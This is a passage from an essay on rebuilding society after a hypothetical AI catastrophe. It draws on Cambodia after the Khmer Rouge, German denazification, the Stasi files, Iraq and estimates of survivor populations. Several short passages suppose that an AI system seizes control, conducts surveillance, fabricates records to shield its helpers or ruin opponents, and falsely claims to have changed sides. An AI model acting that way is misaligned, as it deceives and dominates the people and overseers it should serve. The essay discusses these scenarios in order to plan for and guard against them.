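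The UN was much less successful at controlling the government. It was supposed to supervise five key areas, including defence, finance and public security, but it had a few hundred foreign staff for the job, most of whom could not read Khmer, and the officials they were supervising had run the country for thirteen years. Hun Sen's party came second in the election and refused to give up power, and some of its leaders threatened to secede with the eastern provinces. The result was a coalition in which Hun Sen was one of two prime ministers. He removed the other by force in 1997.

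The side that lost the election still employed the police and the district chiefs, so the vote did not settle who actually governed. Later aid did not correct this. *Misruling Cambodia* (2011), a book review, puts foreign aid and cheap loans after the UN's departure at $18 billion and says that leaders spent much of it on mansions, cars and private security forces. Gottesman, quoted in a Phnom Penh Post review of his book, argues that by the 1990s powerful patrons had little incentive to punish their own followers, so "as long as the money flows, officials act with impunity."

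Parts of Cambodian society therefore recovered at very different speeds. The population grew from about 6.6 million in an official count in 1980 to 11.4 million in 1998. Schools, farms and markets were working within a few years, though badly. Institutions that people could challenge and change barely returned.

### What the killing left behind in politics

The effects of the Khmer Rouge on later generations are hard to measure, because the regime may have killed more people in places that were already politically different. In *State Repression, Exit, and Voice*, Bühler and Madestam (2023) use rainfall to address this problem. Too much rain late in Cambodia's wet season floods the rice crop, so communes that happened to be drier than usual had better harvests. The Khmer Rouge sent extra forced labourers to communes where rice was growing well. More labourers meant more surveillance, hunger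 and executions, especially when harvests missed impossible targets.

The study compares communes within the same province and counts a commune $c$ as more exposed if its rainfall in the wet seasons of 1975 to 1977, measured against its own history, was at or below the average for province $p$:

$$\text{Repression}_c = 1 \ \text{ if } \ z_c \leq z_p, \ \text{ otherwise } 0$$

Exposed communes had on average 389 more bodies in known mass graves, a large difference given the mean of 408. American army maps from the early 1970s show no prior differences between exposed and other communes in population density, schools or farmland. Bühler and Madestam also reran the test with rainfall from 64 unrelated three-year periods. In about 4% of them, rainfall was more strongly linked to the number of bodies than in the actual period, so chance is an unlikely but possible explanation.

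They then looked at elections from 2012 to 2017, and at surveys.

| Outcome | Difference in more exposed communes |
|---|---|
| Opposition vote, 2013 national election | 4.9 percentage points higher |
| Support for pluralism | 4.4% of a standard deviation higher |
| Knowledge of politics | 7.0% of a standard deviation higher |
| Participation in local groups | 7.4% of a standard deviation lower |
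| Trust in other people | 12% of a standard deviation lower |
| Gifts to the community and other households | About 7% lower |

The survey differences are small compared with the standard deviation, which measures how widely people's answers vary. The difference in votes is larger, about 13% of the opposition's average share.

At first sight the results conflict, since people who favour democracy might be expected to join things. Bühler and Madestam explain them with a simple model. A person with pluralist views $\theta$ gains a benefit $B(\theta)$ from acting on them, but risks punishment $c$ with probability $p(\theta)$, so acting is worthwhile only when

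$$B(\theta) > p(\theta) \times c$$

Living close to mass killing strengthens people's support for pluralism but also makes them expect worse punishment for expressing it. In a secret ballot, they have almost no chance of being identified, so the first effect is stronger and they vote for the opposition. At a village meeting, everybody can see who speaks, so they stay at home. Consistent with this, people in communes exposed to the killing were more likely to name violence as a leading problem, although recent violence was no more common there.

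People born after the regime fell had similar attitudes, though some of the effects were weaker. Memorials and ceremonies may help explain the similarity. Each 20 May, villagers gather outdoors for a "Day of Anger", with speeches and re-enactments of Khmer Rouge crimes. The effect on the opposition vote was 5.6 points where that date had not been unusually wet in the previous five years, and 2.9 points where it had been unusually wet once, which would have kept people away. The ruling party had used the graves and ceremonies to legitimise itself in the 1980s, but they seem to have won votes for its opponents.

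The study measures the effect of being nearer to the killing in a country where nearly everyone suffered, so it cannot measure the regime's effect on Cambodia as a whole. It finds no lasting difference in wealth. However, Torres-Beltran's *The Economic Legacies of Repression* summarises research by Donald Grasse which found that villages in more repressive zones are poorer today because their people have less education and skill. The two findings can both be right because the studies make different comparisons. In Bühler and Madestam's, the victims came from all over the country and survivors went home, so a commune with many graves had not necessarily lost its own teachers. Grasse compares villages that ended up in harsher or milder zones when the Khmer Rouge redrew the administrative map.

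Secret ballots are important when setting up a government after a catastrophe, because people who are afraid to object may appear to consent in a show of hands. The Khmer Rouge had rewarded people for informing on neighbours and relatives, which gave survivors good reason to distrust one another. An AI system with enough cameras and microphones might not need human informers. Survivors of such a system might trust their neighbours more, but be afraid to talk near a telephone.

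### Three convictions in sixteen years

After the trial of 1979, no Khmer Rouge leader faced an internationally recognised court for almost thirty years. The delay was partly deliberate. In 1996 the government arranged a pardon for Ieng Sary, the former foreign minister, who defected with thousands of fighters. Their defection did much to end the insurgency, which had collapsed by 1999. Pol Pot died in 1998 without facing an international court.

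The Cambodian government and the UN agreed in 2003 to set up a tribunal of Cambodian and foreign judges to try senior leaders and those most responsible for the crimes. It began work in 2006 and delivered its last appeal judgment in September 2022. It convicted three people: Duch, who ran the S-21 prison in Phnom Penh; Nuon Chea, Pol Pot's deputy; and Khieu Samphan, the head of state. It cost about $337 million, or more than $110 million per person convicted.

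The court trying the surviving senior leaders of the Khmer Rouge moved slowly. IRIN's *Did the Khmer Rouge commit genocide?* (2015) reported that the judges were only then turning to genocide, after four years of trials. The genocide convictions came in 2018 and covered only crimes against the Vietnamese and Cham minorities. Most of the dead were ethnic Khmer, and their deaths fell outside the legal definition of genocide, which requires an intent to destroy a national, ethnic, racial or religious group. For those victims, the convictions were for crimes against humanity.

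Hun Sen tried to stall the tribunal, according to *Misruling Cambodia*, and he warned that further prosecutions could restart the war. Cases against several lower-ranking suspects ended without a trial after Cambodian and foreign officials disagreed. Hun Sen's government was led by Khmer Rouge defectors, so it was likely to want few people prosecuted.

The court produced a tested public record, which the trial of 1979 had not, but it gave survivors a smaller part than they might have hoped for. Lesley (2023), in *The Anthropologist as Audience*, notes that only a handful have been able to testify. Partly to fill that gap, an organisation affiliated with the tribunal has offered distressed survivors therapy in which they tell their stories. Survivors of another catastrophe could start collecting testimony in the first year, before they have judges, so that witnesses don't have to wait three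 decades.

### What would be different after an AI catastrophe

The Vietnamese army ended the killing in Cambodia, and food, seed and fuel came from countries the Khmer Rouge had not ruled. Survivors of an AI catastrophe could get such outside help only if the catastrophe were regional. Other states can also do harm, as when Vietnam's rivals helped the Khmer Rouge survive because it was useful against Vietnam. A state might likewise shelter a captured AI system, or decline to destroy its own copy, to use it against a rival.

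Cambodians could also recover with very simple tools. Most had been rice farmers before 1975, and the Khmer Rouge had forced the rest to learn. When the regime fell, a family with seed, a hoe and some rain could start to feed itself. People in a rich country whose AI systems had managed farming and distribution would have far more equipment but much less idea how to manage without it. There were also more than six million Cambodians, far above any estimate of a minimum viable population.

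The largest difference is that the Khmer Rouge were people, so the new government could offer them jobs or pardons, or threaten them with prison. The human helpers of an AI system could respond to the same offers and threats, and survivors should probably make them early, because the helpers may know where the remaining machines are. A deal with the system itself would be much harder to verify. When Ieng Sary's men changed sides, they brought their weapons and the towns they held. If a copy of an AI system announced that it had changed sides, nobody could be sure that it had, or that the other copies had done the same.

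## Germany after Nazi rule and after the Stasi

Cambodia's new rulers employed former Khmer Rouge officers with little attempt to find out what each had done, whereas the Allies who occupied Germany in 1945 tried to find this out about almost everyone. In 1990, after East Germany's communist state had collapsed, Germans again had to decide which officials could keep their jobs, and this time they had the secret police's files.

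Both controlling systems were states made up of people, and both had lost for good. Germany's experience therefore offers little guidance on a system that might restart, but it is one of the best-documented cases of what a country can do with a defeated system's officials, records and laws.

### Denazification

At Potsdam in the summer of 1945, the Allies agreed to dissolve the Nazi party and to remove from public office and senior business posts anyone who had been more than a nominal member. Each occupying power ran its own version of this purge, which became known as *denazification*.

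The Americans vetted Germans most extensively. They first gave officials and job applicants a form with 131 questions about their careers, memberships and income. From March 1946, under the Law for Liberation from National Socialism and Militarism, every adult in the American zone had to fill in a shorter form, and German tribunals sorted those with a case to answer into five groups.

| Group | Who belonged in it | Heaviest penalties |
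|---|---|---|
| I. Major offenders | Nazi leaders and people responsible for grave crimes | Up to ten years in a labour camp, loss of property |
| II. Offenders | Activists, militarists and people who had profited | Up to five years in a labour camp, loss of property |
| III. Lesser offenders | People who deserved a milder judgement | Probation, with a ban on leading posts |
| IV. Followers | Nominal supporters | A payment into a compensation fund |
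| V. Exonerated persons | Members who had resisted and suffered for it | None |

The denazification law applied to 3,623,112 people in the American zone, according to German History in Documents and Images' *Analysis of Denazification Categories in the Western Occupation Zones (1949-1950)*, which reproduces official statistics up to August 1949. Tribunals handled 950,126 cases, and public prosecutors dropped the rest without charges. Amnesties covered 2,504,686 people. The tribunals placed 2.5% of the people they examined in the two most serious categories of offender, which is roughly 24,000 people, or about one in 150 of those to whom the law applied.

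The tribunals had too many cases to judge each one carefully. The zone had about 545 tribunals, and each would have had to decide about 13 cases a day to hear them all within two years. Qualified people who were not compromised were also hard to find, because so many lawyers and officials had been in contact with the Nazis, according to German History in Documents and Images. The AlliiertenMuseum in Berlin lists former resistance fighters, trade unionists and lay judges among the tribunals' members.

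People accused before the denazification tribunals had to prove that they did not belong in a guilty group, the reverse of the rule in a criminal trial. They collected statements from priests, neighbours and employers, which Germans nicknamed "Persil certificates" after a washing powder. The historian Lutz Niethammer called the tribunals a "follower factory" because they classed so many people as mere followers of the Nazis. The tribunals often heard simple cases first and left the serious ones for later, when the Americans wanted to finish. The Americans ended their programme in March 1948. As a result, people who had done worse could receive lighter penalties than minor party members who had faced a tribunal in 1946.

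Walter Dorn, who advised the American general Lucius Clay on denazification, had foreseen part of the problem. *Clays Entnazifizierungsberater 1946/47* reports that he warned officials drafting the law to leave mere followers out. Two later amnesties exempted many followers anyway. The first, in July 1946, covered people born after 1 January 1919. The second, in February 1947, covered disabled people and those with a taxable income of no more than 3,630 marks a year.

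The British required fewer people to fill in a questionnaire. *Die Entnazifizierung* (2011), a briefing by the German parliament's research service (Wissenschaftliche Dienste des Deutschen Bundestages), says that only public officials, employees and job applicants had to do so in their zone. By the end of 1945 the British had assessed 538,806 forms and found that 43,288 people had to be dismissed and another 28,585 could be. Germans later sat on committees for separate trades, including teachers, electricity workers and chimney sweeps, but could not make their own inquiries. A British security office made the final decision and gave no reasons. The French were more lenient still, and in July 1948 they amnestied all ordinary party members. The Soviet authorities filled the top administrative posts in their zone with communists and others they considered suitable.

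Survivors with few trained investigators would do better to copy the British and vet only people who hold or want positions of power. They should also hear the most serious cases first, while witnesses are available and the public still cares. But they should give reasons for their decisions and allow appeals, because having a security office decide cases in secret is a bad way to introduce the rule of law.

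### Officials who were hard to replace

In 1945, most of the people who knew how to run a German town had done so for the Nazis. The Americans dismissed so many of them that the American zone soon ran short of administrators. The British and French put keeping services running ahead of a thorough purge when the two aims conflicted, and they were more lenient toward entire occupational groups.

Many of the dismissed officials returned to public jobs. In May 1951 the West German parliament gave most officials who had lost their posts at the end of the war a right to public employment, and required public employers to reserve a fifth of their posts for them. The law excluded people in the top two denazification groups and most former members of the Gestapo, the Nazi secret police. In their 2016 history of the federal justice ministry, Manfred Görtemaker and Christoph Safferling found that 90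 of the 170 lawyers who held senior posts there between 1949 and 1973 had been Nazi party members. Hans Globke, who had co-written a legal commentary on the Nuremberg race laws, ran the chancellor's office from 1953 to 1963.

*Purge of Nazis in Germany*, a newspaper report published in The Press in May 1950, describes American officials' findings that more than 2,000 former tribunal workers had no job. Reinstated party members often controlled hiring and refused to employ them, and some public employers had kept posts vacant until former Nazis could fill them. Survivors who want honest people to judge collaborators would have to guarantee those people a job afterwards.

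At the end of 1950, John McCloy, the American high commissioner, conceded that the programme's tribunals had many problems but judged their results positive overall, according to German History in Documents and Images. He also said that continuing to exclude millions of people would not have helped stabilise German society. The philosopher Hermann Lübbe argued in 1983 that general discretion about individual pasts had helped turn the Nazis' followers into citizens of a democracy.

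Lübbe's argument is hard to test, because West Germany also had foreign troops, a new constitution and a long economic boom. The discretion also harmed people, since those whom Nazi courts had persecuted could face the same judges again in the 1950s, and most of those who had taken part in mass murder never stood trial. Still, democracy took root even though much of the civil service had worked for a dictatorship. These officials had returned to their jobs without the party or the police state that had made them dangerous.

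### Iraq in 2003

The American-led occupation of Iraq removed officials faster and had fewer troops to deal with the consequences. On 16 May 2003 its administrator, Paul Bremer, barred members of the four highest ranks of Saddam Hussein's Baath party from public employment. He also removed all full party members from the top three layers of management in ministries, state companies, universities and hospitals. A week later he dissolved the armed forces, which had about 385,000 members.

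Bremer's staff expected the party order to affect about 20,000 people. Estimates of how many people lost their jobs range from about 30,000 to about 100,000. Thousands of them were schoolteachers, who had often joined the party to get work or promotion. Bremer later said his mistake was handing the process to Iraqi politicians, who applied it much more widely than he intended.

Critics, including American officers who had planned to recall the army, argue that the orders put trained and armed men out of work, humiliated them and gave the insurgency recruits. Some former officers later held senior positions in Islamic State. Bremer's defenders reply that the army had already gone home, that looters had stripped its barracks, and that Iraq's Shia and Kurdish majority would not have accepted the return of a mostly Sunni officer corps that had attacked them. After former soldiers protested, the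 occupation authorities began paying most of them a monthly stipend.

The Allies had dissolved the German army completely without provoking an insurgency, so dissolution alone can't explain the insurgency in Iraq. But the Allies held millions of German soldiers prisoner, and the Americans alone had about 1.6 million troops in Germany on the day it surrendered. In Iraq, about 150,000 coalition troops faced 25 million people. Troop numbers don't settle the dispute, because Iraq also had hostile neighbours and a sectarian conflict. Still, survivors of an AI catastrophe would probably face a situation closer to Iraq's than Germany's. If they dismiss people who have weapons, or who know how to disable a power station, they should begin paying them the same day.

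### Rules that no majority may change

In July 1948 the three Western military governors authorised the heads of the West German states to call an assembly to write a constitution. The constitution had to be democratic and federal, and to protect individual rights. German politicians drafted it, but the governors intervened when they thought the draft gave the central government too much power, especially over taxes. The governors approved the final text, called the Basic Law, in May 1949. Every state parliament except Bavaria's ratified it, and there was no referendum.

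The drafters of the Basic Law had the Enabling Act of March 1933 in mind. Two-thirds of the deputies present in parliament had voted for that act, which let Hitler's cabinet make laws on its own, even laws that departed from the constitution. Article 79 of the Basic Law still allows amendments by two-thirds of both houses, but an amendment must expressly change the text, so a government cannot quietly legislate around the constitution. No majority, however large, may amend away the principles of Articles 1 and 20, which include human dignity, democracy and the rule of law, or the division of the country into states with a say in legislation.

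Other safeguards make it harder to take over the state from within. Parliament can remove a chancellor only by electing another, so parties that agree only on opposing a government cannot bring it down and leave nobody in charge. A constitutional court can strike down laws and can ban parties that seek to abolish the democratic order. It banned a neo-Nazi party in 1952 and the Communist party in 1956. The power to ban parties is risky in a country recovering from a controlling system, because a government can accuse any opponent of sympathy with the old order. Giving the decision to a court lowers that risk, as long as the government does not choose all the judges.

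An unamendable clause works only if people obey the court that enforces it. During the 1933 vote on the Enabling Act, the Communist deputies were under arrest or in hiding and Nazi paramilitaries stood in and around the chamber, and better drafting would not have stopped them. Until 1955 the Basic Law also had a guarantor that few constitutions have, because the occupying powers kept the right to resume full authority. The clause does not bind the country forever, since Article 146 provides that the Basic Law lapses when the German people freely adopt another constitution.

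### What the Marshall Plan paid for

In 1947, industrial production in the three Western zones was about a third of its 1938 level. From 1948 to 1951 the United States gave Western Europe about $13 billion under the Marshall Plan, of which West Germany received about $1.4 billion. In a 1993 essay, the economists J. Bradford DeLong and Barry Eichengreen call the plan history's most successful structural adjustment programme. They argue that the aid was too small to explain the recovery through the investment it funded or the infrastructure it rebuilt. The aid came to about 2.5% of the recipients' combined national income.

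A rough calculation shows why. Suppose that the recipients had spent all of the aid on new equipment that earned a generous 20% a year. Each year of aid would then have raised annual output by

$$0.025 \times 0.20 = 0.005$$

or half of one per cent. Four years of aid would have raised it by about 2%, whereas West German industrial output more than doubled between 1948 and 1951. The calculation leaves out bottlenecks, since a shipload of cotton can restart a mill that is worth far more than the cotton, but DeLong and Eichengreen doubt that bottlenecks were important enough to change the conclusion.

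DeLong and Eichengreen think the conditions attached to Marshall Plan aid mattered more than the money. Recipients had to promise to balance their budgets, stabilise their currencies and open up trade. They also had to pay the equivalent of the aid in their own currency into funds that they could spend only with American consent. DeLong and Eichengreen argue that this strengthened politicians who wanted to free prices and trade, while the aid made the change less painful for everyone else. Workers could agree to limit their wage demands, and employers to invest, because neither side was desperate.

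The historian Alan Milward argued in 1984 that the aid did little for growth directly and that the United States could not remake Europe to its own design. His second point also weakens DeLong and Eichengreen's argument, because conditions have little effect on governments that can ignore them. West Germany was less able to refuse than France or Britain because it was under occupation. Its currency reform came before much of the aid arrived.

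After a regional AI catastrophe, unaffected countries could similarly make their aid depend on inspections of data centres or a date for elections. Such conditions cost the donor little and might do more good than extra money.

### Opening the Stasi's files

East Germany's Ministry for State Security, known as the Stasi, relied more on information than on open violence. In the 1980s it had about 85,000 regular employees and 142,000 unofficial informers, together more than 1% of the population. The informers kept their ordinary jobs and reported on friends, colleagues and neighbours. Someone could lose a promotion or a university place because of a bad report, often without knowing why, and their relatives could suffer as well.

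When the regime began to fall in late 1989, Stasi officers started destroying their records. Citizens occupied the local offices from early December and the Berlin headquarters in January 1990. They saved about 111 kilometres of files and some 16,000 sacks of torn paper. Archivists have been piecing the torn paper together since. The foreign espionage branch got permission to dissolve itself and destroyed most of its records.

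The reformers also destroyed some records themselves. In February 1990 the Round Table, where opposition groups negotiated with the old regime, ordered the destruction of the Stasi's magnetic tapes of personal data. Its members feared that the secret police or a later government could use the tapes to search for people. They kept the paper files, which were much slower to search. Archivists lost a useful index, but the decision was reasonable because nobody knew who would be in power a year later.

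The West German government wanted to tightly limit access to the Stasi files after reunification. East German activists occupied part of the Stasi headquarters again in September 1990 and went on hunger strike to keep the files open and in the East. Since January 1992 people have been able to read what the Stasi collected on them. Archivists black out private information about third parties, but a reader can ask for the real names of the informers. Opponents of opening the files had predicted revenge killings. These did not happen, though many friendships and some marriages ended.

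Employers used the Stasi files to vet their staff. The reunification treaty allowed them to dismiss public employees who had worked for the Stasi, if keeping them seemed unacceptable. Employees filled in questionnaires about their past, and employers could check the answers by sending requests to the archive, which received more than 1.7 million of them. Each employer decided case by case, so Saxony was strict and Brandenburg was much more lenient. In 1997 the constitutional court ruled that employers should not ask about Stasi work that had ended before 1970.

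The Stasi files made this vetting better informed than denazification, because employers could rely less on membership, rank and character references from priests. Dismissed staff were also easier to replace. Tens of thousands of officials and judges came from West Germany, whereas in 1945 there was no other German state to supply them. East Germans lost influence as a result, and many resented being governed by newcomers who earned more than they did.

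### How long the damage to trust lasted

As with the killings in Cambodia, the lasting harm of surveillance is hard to measure, because the Stasi may have sent more informers to places that were already different. Lichter, Löffler and Siegloch (2019) used the way East Germany was organised to get around this problem in *The Long-Term Costs of Government Surveillance*, which appeared in an economics journal in 2021.

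East Germany's central government made nearly all policy in Berlin, and its 15 districts merely carried it out. The Stasi was an exception. Each of its district offices chose its own methods, and some recruited far more informers than others. Lichter and colleagues therefore compared neighbouring counties on opposite sides of a district border, which had similar economies and histories but belonged to different Stasi districts. In simplified form, they estimated

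$$Y_i = \alpha + \beta S_c + \nu_b + \text{controls} + \varepsilon_i$$

Here $Y_i$ is an outcome for person $i$, such as trust or income, and $S_c$ is the share of informers in county $c$, where that person lived in 1989. The effect of surveillance is $\beta$, while $\nu_b$ accounts for whatever the two counties in pair $b$ had in common and $\varepsilon_i$ is the unexplained part of the outcome.

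A county might still have had more informers than its neighbour for local reasons, such as having more dissidents. The study therefore used only the part of $S_c$ that was predictable from the average for the other counties in the same district. That average reflects the district office's habits rather than anything peculiar to the county.

Informers who actively spied made up 0.38% of a county's population on average, ranging from 0.12% to 1.03%. The table shows how one standard deviation more surveillance, or about 14 extra informers per 10,000 people, affected East Germans whom a household survey followed from 1990 to 2010.

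| Outcome | Effect of one standard deviation more informers |
|---|---|
| Trust in strangers | 0.10 standard deviations lower |
| Interest in politics | 0.26 standard deviations lower |
| Intention to vote | 4.5 percentage points lower |
| Monthly income of people in work | €84 lower, or a little over 5% |
| Share of time unemployed | 1.4 percentage points higher |
| Chance of becoming self-employed | 1.6 percentage points lower |

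The loss of income is about what 0.6 fewer years of schooling would cause, and lower educational attainment seems to explain much of it. Across East Germany, people in counties with more informers were slightly more trusting, but when the study compared pairs of neighbouring counties, people in the county with more informers were less trusting.

Lichter and colleagues also checked whether the paired counties had differed before the Stasi existed. Informer numbers were not associated with turnout, extremist voting or unemployment in the 1920s and 1930s. Controlling for political arrests hardly changed the estimates. The self-employment result is the weakest and narrowly failed two stricter statistical tests. Like the Cambodian study, this one can only compare heavier exposure with lighter exposure, since every county had informers.

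Opening the archive cannot have caused the lower turnout in more heavily watched counties, because it was already present in the elections of 1990, more than a year before people could read their files. Differences in income and unemployment appeared only in the mid-1990s, which fits the idea that people who trust others less do worse once they depend on contracts and new employers. The effects were smaller for respondents' children, born from 1974 onwards, who had spent only part of their childhood under the regime.

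Living near the killing in Cambodia also lowered trust, but it made people more politically engaged, while heavier surveillance in East Germany made them less engaged. The studies differ too much to explain this with confidence, but open violence may give people a clear grievance, while secret informing may make them doubt everyone, including politicians who promise change. An AI system could use both open violence and secret informing, so a new government should not assume that people who don't vote are content.

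### Records, staff and laws after an AI system

The Stasi's files were useful because its officers did not expect outsiders to read them. An AI system might record far more, including every order it gave and who carried it out, but it could also invent records to protect its helpers or ruin its opponents. Investigators should therefore copy the logs before anyone restarts or wipes a machine, read them only on computers with no network connection, and never convict or dismiss someone based on a log alone.

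Keeping a copy of the system is riskier than keeping Stasi files, because an intact AI model might run again. Investigators may still want a copy to learn why the system acted as it did and whether other systems share the fault. If survivors cannot guard it securely, they should keep the logs and destroy the model. They would also have to decide what to do with the system's files on private citizens, which the next government could search in seconds. The rule that people may read their own file but not their neighbour's would suit these records, and survivors could delete the searchable index, as the Round Table did.

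Denazification sorted people largely by membership and rank, and an AI system may have neither a party nor ranks. A few technicians might have kept it running without knowing what the system was doing, and others might have obeyed because it threatened their children. Millions might have followed its instructions at work because they thought their manager had sent them. Vetting by job title would unfairly punish many of these people and might leave nobody able to run the grid. It would make more sense to ask what people did after learning what the system was, and what choice they had.

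There may also be too few guilty people to satisfy the public. The developers may be dead, or they may have been careless without breaking any law. Survivors who lost their families could then turn against engineers in general, which would be unjust and would deprive survivors of the people they most need. A public inquiry with the power to find that nobody intended the catastrophe could help prevent this, if it started early and published its evidence.

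Survivors would have to vet machines as well as people. Much of the software that a controlling system used to ration food or dispatch trains might be harmless and badly needed. The British practice of examining each trade separately would work here, with stricter checks for software that controls electricity or weapons than for software that prints timetables.

A new constitution could forbid any government to give an AI system the power to make laws or command the police, and could put that rule beyond amendment, as Article 79 of Germany's Basic Law does for democracy. A permanent rule about who may govern is easier to defend than a permanent ban on the technology, because it would not deprive later generations of anything they need for their own recovery. In its early years, West Germany had an occupying army to back its constitution. Survivors without one would have to divide the means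 of enforcement among themselves, for example by letting several regions hold the keys to the main data centres, so that no government could break the rule alone.

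## Rebuilding from scattered survivors

Germany and Cambodia each had millions of survivors, and other countries could send them food and officials. After a worldwide catastrophe, there may be no other countries to send help, and people in one valley may not know whether anyone is alive in the next. Luisa Rodriguez has tried to estimate whether people in that position would die out. In a second piece, she asks whether survivors would ever rebuild an industrial society.

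She works through three imaginary catastrophes and supposes that civilisation collapses after each one. She uses "collapse" to mean that almost all the world's industrial food, water, power, transport and communication systems, and its working governments, fail together for more than six months.

| | Case 1 | Case 2 | Case 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Her example | A limited pandemic | Nuclear war | War with nuclear and biological weapons |
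| Immediate deaths | 50% | 90% | 99.99% |
| Immediate survivors | 4 billion | 800 million | 800,000 |
| Infrastructure | No major damage | Major damage | Extensive damage |
| Climate | Unchanged | Severe cooling for up to a decade | Temporary cooling, perhaps more severe |
| People alive after the worst years | Tens of millions or more | Hundreds of thousands to hundreds of millions | Probably tens of thousands |
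| Extinction within a generation | Exceedingly unlikely | Very unlikely | Fairly unlikely |

Rodriguez doubts that Case 1 would bring civilisation down everywhere. She thinks extinction becomes more likely than not once the number of survivors falls to somewhere between 80,000 and 8,000, even with the climate and infrastructure intact. These are personal judgements, and she says she spent only an hour or two on several of the questions behind them.

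None of Rodriguez's cases involves an AI system. Greenblatt's guess that a takeover would kill about half of humanity matches the death toll in her Case 1, but she assumes that whatever killed people in that case has stopped. The climate effects in her cases are also all temporary, so her estimates do not cover a system that has permanently ruined the biosphere.

### Living on what is left

Survivors could eat the food left in shops and grain stores before they had to live off the land. They could also salvage matches, tarpaulins, tools, medicines and fuel. Rodriguez calls the time these goods last the *grace period*, a term from Lewis Dartnell's *The Knowledge* (2014), a manual for restarting civilisation.

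The length of the grace period depends on how many people share the goods. Rodriguez calculates that billions of survivors would use them up within several months to a year. She expects armed groups to fight over them until so few people are left that the remaining supplies might last a decade. In Case 3, even the scarcest goods would in theory last 50 years, so the limit is how fast they spoil. Petrol goes off after about five years and diesel after about ten.

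A commenter on her post strongly disagrees about Case 1, arguing that if a disease kills half the population, each survivor has twice as much stored food, good farmland and easily reached oil as before. Farming makes up only about 5% of the world economy, and much of that effort goes into luxuries such as meat. The Black Death did not reduce food production per head among survivors. Another commenter replies that workers might stay at home for fear of infection, and that soldiers could not realistically replace them.

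The grace period also gives people time to learn. Rodriguez discusses European explorers who starved where local people lived well. The men of the Franklin expedition in the Arctic, for example, could not hunt as the Inuit did. She checked a popular survival handbook for the knowledge these explorers lacked and found nearly all of it. The survivors in her scenario would also have lighters and knives, so they could put off learning the hardest skills.

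Many people would already know how to grow their own food. Rodriguez estimates that there are one to two billion subsistence farmers, and expects at least 10% of them to keep the land, skills and seed they need. The people best able to feed themselves would therefore be those who had depended least on industry and AI systems. Engineers from the cities would have to learn from them, which would give farmers a strong position in any argument about who governs.

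### How many groups would have to fail

Extinction requires every group of survivors to die out, and this is Rodriguez's main reason for optimism. If there are $n$ groups, each with a chance $q$ of dying out, and their fates are independent, then

$$P(\text{extinction}) = q^n$$

If the 800,000 people in Case 3 live in 800 groups of 1,000, and each group has a 99% chance of dying out, the chance that all of them die out is about one in 3,000. If they live in 80 groups of 10,000, each with the same 99% chance, it is 45%. Rodriguez thinks 99% is far too pessimistic for groups that large. At 90%, the highest figure she would accept, the chance that all 80 groups die out falls to about one in 5,000.

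The result depends on independence. Rodriguez defends the assumption by pointing out that a drought, a poisoned well or a quarrel affects some groups and leaves others alone. She accepts that a nuclear winter would affect everyone to some degree, and that all survivors might share the same shock and distrust. If there is also a chance $c$ of something that kills every group wherever it lives, then

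$$P(\text{extinction}) = c + (1 - c)\,q^n$$

If $c$ is 5%, the chance of extinction is at least 5% whether there are 80 groups or 80,000, because spreading out protects people from local disasters but not from a worldwide one.

Survivors should not take the formula as a reason to split into as many groups as possible, because $q$ rises as groups get smaller.

### Chance, genes and growth

A very small group can die out through bad luck alone. If a band of ten people raises five children, the probability that all five are the same sex is one in sixteen. Rodriguez allows that Case 3 could leave 80,000 bands of ten. If each raised five children, about 5,000 of the bands would have no possible couples in the next generation unless they met outsiders.

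Rodriguez puts the minimum viable population at 100 to 1,000 people, with a reasonable balance of the sexes. Other published thresholds vary far more, because they allow for different dangers over different periods. In 1980 the geneticist Ian Franklin proposed 50 breeding individuals to avoid serious inbreeding in the short term and 500 to keep a species' capacity to evolve. Richard Frankham and colleagues argued in 2014 for doubling both numbers. A 2007 review of 212 species found a median of about 4,200 individuals. One team calculated in 2018 that 98 people would be enough for an imaginary starship if they followed strict rules about who had children with whom. The anthropologist Cameron Smith had recommended 14,000 to 44,000.

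Franklin's numbers refer to the *effective population size*, $N_e$. This is the size of an idealised population, in which people pair at random and all have the same chance of leaving children, that would lose genetic diversity as fast as the real one does. After $t$ generations, the share of diversity that remains is

$$\left(1 - \frac{1}{2N_e}\right)^t$$

With $N_e$ at 50, a population keeps about 90% of its diversity after ten generations, or roughly 250 years. With $N_e$ at 10, it keeps about 60%. The effective size is usually smaller than the headcount. If fighting has left a group of 100 adults with 10 men and 90 women, its effective size is at most

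$$\frac{4 \times 10 \times 90}{10 + 90} = 36$$

A group loses genetic diversity fastest while it is small, so growth limits the loss. A group that starts with $N_e$ at 50 and grows by 2% a year would lose only about 3% of its diversity in total. A group that falls below a threshold can still recover. Rodriguez cites research that traces today's 10 million Ashkenazi Jews to about 350 people who lived 600 to 800 years ago. Their descendants have higher rates of some inherited diseases, such as Tay–Sachs, but the population grew by around 1.5% a year on average.

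At a steady growth rate $g$, a group of 1,000 reaches one million after

$$t = \frac{\ln 1000}{\ln(1 + g)}$$

years, which is about 690 years at 1% a year and 350 years at 2%. Setbacks add up. If one famine each century killed 30% of the population, growth of 1% in ordinary years would take about 1,080 years to produce a million people.

Most farming societies before 1700 grew by less than 0.1% a year on average, and at 0.1% a population takes about 6,900 years to grow a thousandfold. Survivors could grow faster because they would have empty land and some knowledge of hygiene and medicine. Rodriguez points out that latrines, handwashing and a drink of water, sugar and salt for people with diarrhoea save many lives and need hardly any technology. But growth of 2% a year requires the average woman to raise more than three children to adulthood, and people in rich countries now have far fewer.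 A council worried about population size might try to force women to have more children. The growth figures don't justify this, because a group growing at 1% also survives and only takes longer to reach a million.

### Keeping difficult skills

A group can have enough people to avoid inbreeding and still be too small to support a doctor. The anthropologist Joseph Henrich has argued that small, isolated populations lose skills, and his main example is Tasmania. Rising seas cut the island off from mainland Australia more than 10,000 years ago, and archaeologists have found that its few thousand inhabitants later stopped making bone tools and largely stopped eating fish.

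Rodriguez summarises his explanation with his own analogy of a photocopier. Most learners end up slightly worse than their teacher, as a copy is slightly worse than the original. In a large population, a few learners will surpass the teacher through talent or luck, and the next generation can copy them. In a small one there may be nobody that good, so the skill declines. Henrich put this into an equation in 2004:

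$$\Delta \bar{z} = -\alpha + \beta(0.577 + \ln N)$$

The left side is the change in average skill from one generation to the next. On the right, $\alpha$ is how far a typical copy falls short, $\beta$ measures how much learners differ from one another, and $N$ is the number of people learning from the same best teacher. The skill survives only if $N$ is large enough to make the right side at least zero. That takes about 230 people if $\alpha$ is six times $\beta$, and about 1,670 for a harder skill with $\alpha$ eight times $\beta$.

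In this model, contact between groups can matter more than total population. Twenty thousand people split evenly among a hundred isolated villages would lose the harder skill, but 2,000 people in ten villages of the same size would keep it if their young people could all train with the same master.

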